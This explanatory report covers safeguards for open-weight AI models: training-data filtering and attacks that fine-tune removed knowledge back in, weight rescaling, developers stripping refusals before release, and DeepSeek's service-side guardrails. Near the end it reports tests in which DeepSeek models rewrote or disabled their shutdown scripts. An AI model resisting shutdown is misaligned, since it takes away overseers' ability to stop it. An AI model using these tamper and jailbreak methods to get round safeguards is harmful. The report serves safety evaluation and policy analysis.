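The strong filter skipped the second step, the classifier, and removed every document the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. A weaker filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even when both steps were used throughout.

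In one test, the word search caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Its word list included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the strong filter also removed many ordinary medical documents.

### What the models didn't learn

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, and always picking the longest scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the other three. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

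| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely lowered scores on the general tests. On the harder version of the biothreat questions, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing, but on the other version it removed less than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The unfiltered model was also weak to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model with much more training, scored 64.6% on the first test.

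### How much further training the models withstood

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the target subjects. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model "circuit breaking", extra training that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text. The filtered models resisted tampering better, except against one attack that altered a model's internal signals as it answered multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models held up. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its letters is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

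Casper overstated the evidence when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands more.

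Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. They treat a run of that size as enough to reverse the safeguard, whereas the original team reported that the models withstood it. This difference matters less than it seems, because a run ten times as long would still cost only about $500.

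O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker is finding suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences but left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest models lost the most ability on viral proteins and cost the most to restore. Even at 3 billion parameters, though, fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are in public databases, recovered the loss for $47 to $79. The tests measured how well the models predicted proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

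### Better filters and active suppression

Filtering out whole documents misses pieces of knowledge inside otherwise harmless ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one-thirtieth of the computing used to train the document-filtered model and 1/7,000 of that used to train the token-filtered model.

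Those figures show how little the models learned in the first place, not how hard it is to teach them later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much text that later teaching takes, also using medicine. After document filtering, a model with 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien's team used, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, and may do so well before it can answer questions about them.

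Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This increased the amount of text needed twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little damage to general ability. That was still only 0.01% of the amount the model had originally trained on.

### Knowledge from outside, and harms that need none

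An operator can also supply the missing knowledge without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking interfered with this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

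A home agent with web search could look up papers in the same way. The team points out that a person can also find any text a search tool can find, so the model adds little. But a novice may need more help understanding a paper than finding it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and that it has not produced durable safeguards for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

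Filtering the training data helps less against harmful tendencies, or tasks like writing a convincing scam email, because neither depends on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found this filtering ineffective. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, since a fact that appears in many papers will probably remain. But developers rarely publish how much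 they filtered, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or the method works less well on larger models.

### The challenge from rescaled weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the apparent resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may have little to do with missing knowledge. The argument relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers.

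A language model calculates how strongly the words in a text should influence each other by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone multiplies the query weights by 8 and divides the key weights by 8, the products don't change, so the model's output stays the same. But fine-tuning adjusts the query and key weights separately, so it now proceeds differently.

A model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and an output of $ab$ shows why. Let $g$ be the slope of the error with respect to the output, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$. For small steps, the output changes by about:

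$$-\eta g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the bracket equals 2. With $a = 8$ and $b = 1/8$, the output is the same but the bracket is about 64, so one step moves the output about 32 times as far. Steps that are too large overshoot, so rescaling can slow learning as well as speed it up.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each of the original models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept 100 others for testing.

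| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Typical updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling required one pass over the weights and no extra data. It let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions, and it made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. In their introduction, the researchers infer that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once they account for rescaling.

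The results don't support a conclusion that broad. Rescaling cut the filtered model's deficit on new questions from about 15 points to 6, and 100 questions are too few to say much about the remaining 6. The attack was also far smaller than the original, with 293 updates instead of 10,000 steps. It trained the models on test questions rather than scientific papers, and it included the questions that O'Brien's team had dropped because models could answer them from the answer options alone. It used plain gradient descent, and other training methods may respond differently to rescaling.

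The slowed unfiltered model is not safe either. Rescaling leaves its answers unchanged, so at release it still contains everything it had learned about the target subjects, and an attacker could get that information just by asking. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the full set of questions before any attack, so its score of 42.7% after fine-tuning suggests that the training damaged its knowledge.

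The challenge is much stronger against the idea that missing information can *guarantee* slow recovery. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a very small example. Suppose the input $x$ is always 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. Released with $a = 0$, it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Its average error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives:

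$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

The model now gets every answer right. It had not learned the answers before, but it already had everything it needed to learn them. Similarly, a language model that has learned general biology well might quickly learn a missing branch of it.

If the challenge is correct, developers can't infer how well a model resists fine-tuning from what they removed from its training data, and the number of fine-tuning steps it withstood is weak evidence unless the testers also tried rescaling its weights. Filtered models would still know less when released, and an attacker would still need suitable text to train them on. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

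*DETER*, published the following month, bears on the dispute, though it isn't a reply. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used whichever learning rate and schedule restored the knowledge fastest, so a poorly chosen learning rate can't explain their results. Suppression still made a large difference, but with filtering alone the knowledge returned quickly. Repeating the original 10,000-step attack on rescaled models would give a more direct answer.

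### Tamper-resistant training

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. It was meant to make safeguards survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps or more. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams later tested TAR's durability and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison partly because it was so expensive and delicate. The *TamperBench* results show that such safeguards had not improved much by 2026. Suppressing knowledge during the original training, as in *DETER*, is more promising, but so far it has been tested only on small models and a harmless subject.

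### Compared with a filter around the model

| | Wrapper guardrail | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | Building a guard model, or nothing if one already exists | Under 1% more computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but only before training |
| Cost to the operator | Memory, time and false alarms | Weaker answers on the missing subject |
| Who can undo it | Anyone who controls the code | Anyone with suitable text and the skill to fine-tune, or who can supply documents in the prompt |
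| Correction after release | A new filter works with the old weights, if operators install it | A new training run, and old copies stay in use |

Filtering takes more skill to undo, but as with refusals, one person can do it and share the result.

Removing too little data is also harder to correct than removing too much. A hospital can make up for some of the loss from excessive filtering by giving the model the relevant documents, but nobody can take dangerous knowledge out of copies that people have already downloaded. Training a corrected model is expensive, too. One *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 GPU hours to train, or roughly $63,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, and the models people would most want to correct are far larger.

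## Release tests for gpt-oss and Inkling that assume refusals will be removed

Developers can't undo a release, so they have to find out beforehand how a model could be misused. A serious attacker will remove the model's refusals first, so developers also need to test it without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the refusals and tested the result. The AI company Thinking Machines did the same before releasing its Inkling models in July 2026.

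### What a test with the refusals in place misses

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards such as refusals and the same model without them. They work at FAR.AI, a research group that later tested Inkling.

Nobody has published a test made of real questions about building weapons with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky. The researchers therefore combined two simpler measurements. The first, $a$, is the share of harmless but related biology questions that the model answers correctly. The second, $c$, is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. Their estimate of dangerous ability is the product:

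$$E = a \times c$$

They applied this to Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Suppose removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models. The gap would then be $0.55 \times 0.90 \approx 0.50$ for the smallest and $0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$ for the largest. With safeguards in place, both would score under 0.05. A developer who tested only the original models would see almost no increase in danger with size, even though the stripped versions became steadily more capable. The researchers found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family.

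The product is a crude measure. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these WMDP-Bio questions, so the smallest model's 55% reflects very little knowledge. The product therefore understates the real difference between small and large models. It may also overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. The study covered only two families of models, both now old.

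Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their open models and found no sign that any of the companies had tested for dangerous abilities after trying to remove the safeguards. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing. This brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without making the model less capable. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons, and separately at hacking.

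OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under its safety rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

The researchers compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model with clever prompts.

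| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that outsiders rarely have | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
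| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The third test shows why the refusals had to be removed. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The modified version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in published procedures, despite extra training to fix that weakness.

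SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking did little better than the original, which had never refused the hacking tasks and so had no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. On the hardest set of separate hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

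### From the results to the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even when trained with OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI also answered no to the second question, because at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

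That second answer depends on what counts as "significant". The modified gpt-oss was clearly the best open model on one of the four tests, and the researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. The comparison was also uneven, because they had trained gpt-oss for the tests and given it web access but hadn't done the same for its rivals. This should exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the case for releasing it. But it also means that the other models, which were already public, could be more dangerous than they appeared in the tests.

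OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the recommendations METR considered urgent. The one OpenAI addressed only partly was a request for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

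The thresholds matter because a lot depended on a few laboratory tests. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but the one on errors in published procedures. Without the thresholds, an outsider can see that gpt-oss scored below experts on that test, but not how much higher it could have scored before OpenAI called it High. METR also didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

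### Inkling's tests

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete. The company released them on 30 July. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory and Inkling-Small needs at least 180, so most people who want their own copy will have to rent a machine.

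Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided. Its internal tests covered three areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking, including whether the models could put their knowledge to use in realistic settings;
- ordinary misuse, both in conversation and when a model can use tools;
- harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless prompts that looked similar.

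In all three, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested for harm to vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders. FAR.AI tested what Inkling could contribute to weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its users' work. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open models already allowed. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

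The company then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests because, in its words, "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". It repeated the weapons and hacking tests on these versions, which gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This looks like a milder test than OpenAI's. OpenAI removed the refusals and then tried to improve the model's dangerous skills, while Thinking Machines describes only the first step. It also published no scores for the modified versions, so outsiders have to take "comparable" on trust. But releasing Inkling required less evidence, because several stronger open models were already available. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on a test of general command-line skill, compared with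 82.7% for GLM-5.2, an open model that was already out, and 89.5% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Marginal risk

Both companies relied on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}$$

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a framework for judging open models. They found that research at the time was too limited to show how large the marginal risk was for harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

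The answer depends on what a developer compares the new model with. Suppose researchers could score how much a model helps with a dangerous task on a scale from 0 to 100, and a new open model scores 52 with its refusals removed. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

| Baseline | Baseline score | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Books and web searches, with no AI | 10 | 42 |
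| The best existing open model, refusals removed | 50 | 2 |
| The best closed model, as an attacker can use it through its guardrails | 20 | 32 |
| The best closed model, with no guardrails | 70 | None |

The new model adds very little to what the best open model offers, because someone who wants help with the task can already download something almost as good. Closed models are harder to use as a baseline. The best one is far more capable than the new model, but an attacker who can use only a filtered version of it would gain a lot from the release. If its guardrails are easy to get around, the attacker can already get close to its unfiltered score of 70, and the release adds almost nothing. So a developer who cites closed models to justify an open release is assuming that another developer's service-side guardrails don't work very well.

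The two kinds of baseline sometimes have similar scores. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on the test of practical biological knowledge, and that rival open models did about as well.

Marginal risk also depends on how many people use a model, which ability scores don't measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bad advice to people in distress, which is likely to do more harm as more people use the model giving it. A popular new model could therefore do a lot of this kind of harm even if it is no more capable than its rivals. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

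### When small increases add up

In the made-up example, an increase of 2 points looks acceptable. But once the new model is public, it becomes the baseline for the next one. If nine more releases each scored 2 points higher than the last, each developer could truthfully report that its release had added almost nothing, yet open models would have reached 70, the score of the best closed model without its guardrails.

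The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually raise risk to dangerous levels. OpenAI's own researchers raised the same concern, writing that developers should therefore consider absolute as well as marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. Comparing each release with the latest models hides the growth in total risk that a comparison with a world without modern AI would show. The paper found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used.

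The gpt-oss release shows how quickly the baseline can move. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI cited their progress as the reason gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI might have reached the same decision without them, but its argument would have been weaker. gpt-oss has since become part of the baseline for later models.

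Developers also use open models to train new ones. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. A release can therefore add risk later through models that other companies build with it, and tests of the released model can't measure that risk.

The marginal argument is still correct for each release on its own. With GLM-5.2 available, withholding Inkling would have denied a criminal very little and deprived everyone else of a useful model. But under this argument, only a developer that takes a big step has to stop, so if every step is small, no developer ever does.

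One answer is to add a fixed limit, as OpenAI did by requiring gpt-oss to stay below High after modification, whatever rival models could do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites similar limits in British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers can't yet calculate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so they set limits on abilities instead.

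OpenAI could also loosen its limit. The April 2025 version of its safety rules, quoted by Williams and colleagues, let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer released a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it publicly. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six made some reference to competitors' models in this way. If one company released such a model without comparable safeguards, several others could then lower theirs.

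Thinking Machines set no numerical limit for Inkling. It acknowledges that finding no new dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient" and that its approach must change as its models approach the frontier. It has promised a more detailed framework, including conditions under which it would stop, but until it publishes one, the accumulation problem remains mostly unanswered.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different release threshold. They also recommend lighter testing for models well behind the best closed ones. This could make the problem worse, because as closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities would fall further behind and so need less testing. The framework's fixed "red lines" should prevent the worst outcomes, but only if developers test thoroughly enough to notice when a model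 has crossed one.

### Whether a developer can find the worst case

A developer that modifies its own model learns the most dangerous result it managed to produce. The true worst case is at least that bad:

$$\text{true worst case} \ge \text{worst result found}$$

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail, so Tse and colleagues overstate what these tests show when they describe them as giving tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious, saying that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

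OpenAI knew how it had trained gpt-oss, had better training methods than almost anyone outside the leading labs, and could pay experts for data. Few criminals could match these advantages, so the study is good evidence about what most of them could have done with gpt-oss in 2025.

The gpt-oss test is weaker evidence about better-funded groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download that model and benefit from the start-up's money and expertise for free. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case, and METR wasn't asked to consider it.

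OpenAI also told METR to recommend only changes that it could make within 14 business days. This ruled out any project that needed six months of laboratory work to collect new data. An attacker has no such deadline, because the weights will still be available.

OpenAI's researchers list other reasons they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps; for example, the hacking data included no newly discovered flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had done better by having several AI agents divide up a task. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

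Tools built after release are the hardest of these to allow for. Many of gpt-oss's attempts at hacking failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking skill, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Someone could improve an old model without changing its weights by writing software that keeps track of time and makes the model persist. If a new tool made gpt-oss much better at hacking, OpenAI could repeat the tests and warn people, but it couldn't withdraw the model.

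A developer could allow for some of this uncertainty by requiring the modified model to score well below the danger level before release, with a wider margin if the testing was brief or assumed a poorly funded attacker. OpenAI may have done something like this, but outsiders can't check while its thresholds are secret.

### What the developers tell operators

Both companies left removable filters out of their estimates of what a determined attacker could do, but both recommend them to people who run their models. Thinking Machines found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were presented as role-play or worded indirectly. It advises operators not to rely on refusals alone and suggests adding a guard model such as Llama Guard, especially in consumer products and busy services. It also recommends monitoring and per-user request limits. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026)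 repeats this advice.

OpenAI likewise advised some businesses to add safeguards, and it published its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, nearly three months after gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss's written reasoning may contain material that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so operators shouldn't show it to customers without filtering or summarising it first. OpenAI chose not to train the model to keep bad content out of this reasoning, because models trained that way can learn to hide misbehaviour.

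A strict system prompt isn't enough to solve these problems. The gpt-oss models were generally worse than OpenAI's hosted o4-mini at following the system message when a user tried to override it. A separate filter doesn't depend on the chat model following instructions, so it could catch some answers that the system prompt fails to prevent.

Refusals still matter to operators, even though the worst-case tests assume they will be removed. On FORTRESS, which includes harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the closed Claude Fable 5. These differences matter to a company choosing a model for its customer-service chat, though not to a criminal who removes the refusals. If the company chooses Inkling, it has good reason to add the filter that Thinking Machines recommends.

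## DeepSeek with and without its service-side guardrails

A company that puts a filter around an open-weight model needs to know how much difference the filter makes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a useful case because its guardrails apply when people use its models through its website, app or API (a connection for other programs), but not when they download the weights and run the models themselves.

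### Answers that vanished from the app

In January 2025, some people who asked DeepSeek's app about Chinese politics saw an answer appear and then vanish, replaced by a short message suggesting another subject. WIRED reporters asked DeepSeek's R1 model such questions both in the app and in a copy they ran on their own computer with Ollama. The copy didn't censor its answers this way, but it was still biased on some subjects.

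If an answer disappears after the model has written it, software outside the model must have removed it. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of part of DeepSeek's paper on R1, describes risk controls that combine keyword filters with a review by a model. Filters like these stay on the company's servers. The bias that remained when the reporters ran R1 on their own computer came from its training, so deleting a filter could not have fixed it.

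The full R1 was too large for a home computer, so most people who ran "R1" at home used a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it. This made the comparison rough, because some of the differences between the app and a laptop may have come from the model rather than the filter.

This filter mainly protected DeepSeek, which has to follow Chinese rules on online content. A user who wanted to read about the Tiananmen Square protests got no benefit from it and had good reason to use a copy of the model without it.

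### One model, tested both ways

Concordia AI made a cleaner comparison in November 2026, when it tested a single DeepSeek model, V4 Pro 0813, with and without guardrails. DeepSeek had released the model on 13 August. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 800 gigabytes, so anyone who wants a private copy needs a server.

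DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment states that the two agreed the fee in advance, that it did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, covering hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the assessment: 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave, and 7 of how well it resists attacks.

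The result that drew the most attention came from a test of whether the model would let itself be switched off. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script, a short program that would shut it down once the task was done. The model had enough access to change the script, and in one run it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

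The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, the guardrails prevented about 70% of the interference.

How much confidence to put in that depends on the number of runs, which Concordia AI's public summary omits, as Faisal points out. If each rate came from $n$ independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the 28-point difference would be roughly:

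$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.12 \times 0.88}{n}}$$

With 25 runs each, the margin is 23 points, so the true difference could be from 5 to 51 points. With 200 runs each, the margin is 8 points, and the range narrows to between 20 and 36. The guardrails probably helped in either case, but 25 runs would be too few to estimate closely how much.

Faisal also reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 80% of the unguarded runs. If that figure and the 40% describe the same runs, at least half of the runs with interference also showed these signs, because only 20% of all runs showed none. A model that recognises a test might treat the script as a puzzle to solve, or it might behave better than usual. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results, and 40% is not the rate at which the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

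### An instruction and a safer off switch

Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar rate from a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, which it tested through DeepSeek's public API without funding or special access from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun AI explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

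That is a larger drop than the one from DeepSeek's guardrails, and it took only an instruction. The models and tests were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that an instruction works better than a filter. People who run agents on their own machines could still try adding a sentence to the system prompt, which needs no extra memory or second model.

An operator wants the off switch to work, so the person who controls this guardrail has no conflict with the people it protects. The weakness is that the model could edit the script. Like an agent's permission settings, the switch needs to be somewhere the agent can't write to, such as another machine. Even a model that tried to stay on in every run couldn't then rewrite the script, though it might look for another way around it.

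### Jailbreaks, and what the tests left out

Concordia AI also measured how the model held up against adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker keeps rewording a prompt that didn't work. On a 100-point scale, these attacks cut the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points, depending on the kind of risk. DeepSeek's guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. The guardrails are therefore a substantial obstacle for someone attacking the hosted service.

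Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro 0813 with its guardrails on is at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That is useful to customers of DeepSeek's API. A company that downloads the model to avoid sending its data to DeepSeek gets the less safe version, without those guardrails, and has to build its own to make up the difference.

The unguarded results probably still understate what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Concordia AI ran black-box tests through an API, sending prompts and examining the answers without changing the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as people have done with many other models.

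The model's limited abilities are more reassuring. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, including some relevant to troubleshooting lab work. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy if its safeguards are easier to get past. But if a would-be attacker can download any model, the better comparison is with the most capable one whose refusals can be removed.

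Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after people could download the weights, too late to affect that release. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent arranged outside tests of its Hy4 model before release. She also notes that FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

### A separate decision about the weights

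DeepSeek has become more open about how it handles these risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* reports that the company carried out an earlier internal risk evaluation without publishing the results, and that outsiders don't know when it took place or what it covered. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The policy covers mostly the same risks as Concordia AI's evaluation, but combines chemical and biological risks into one area.

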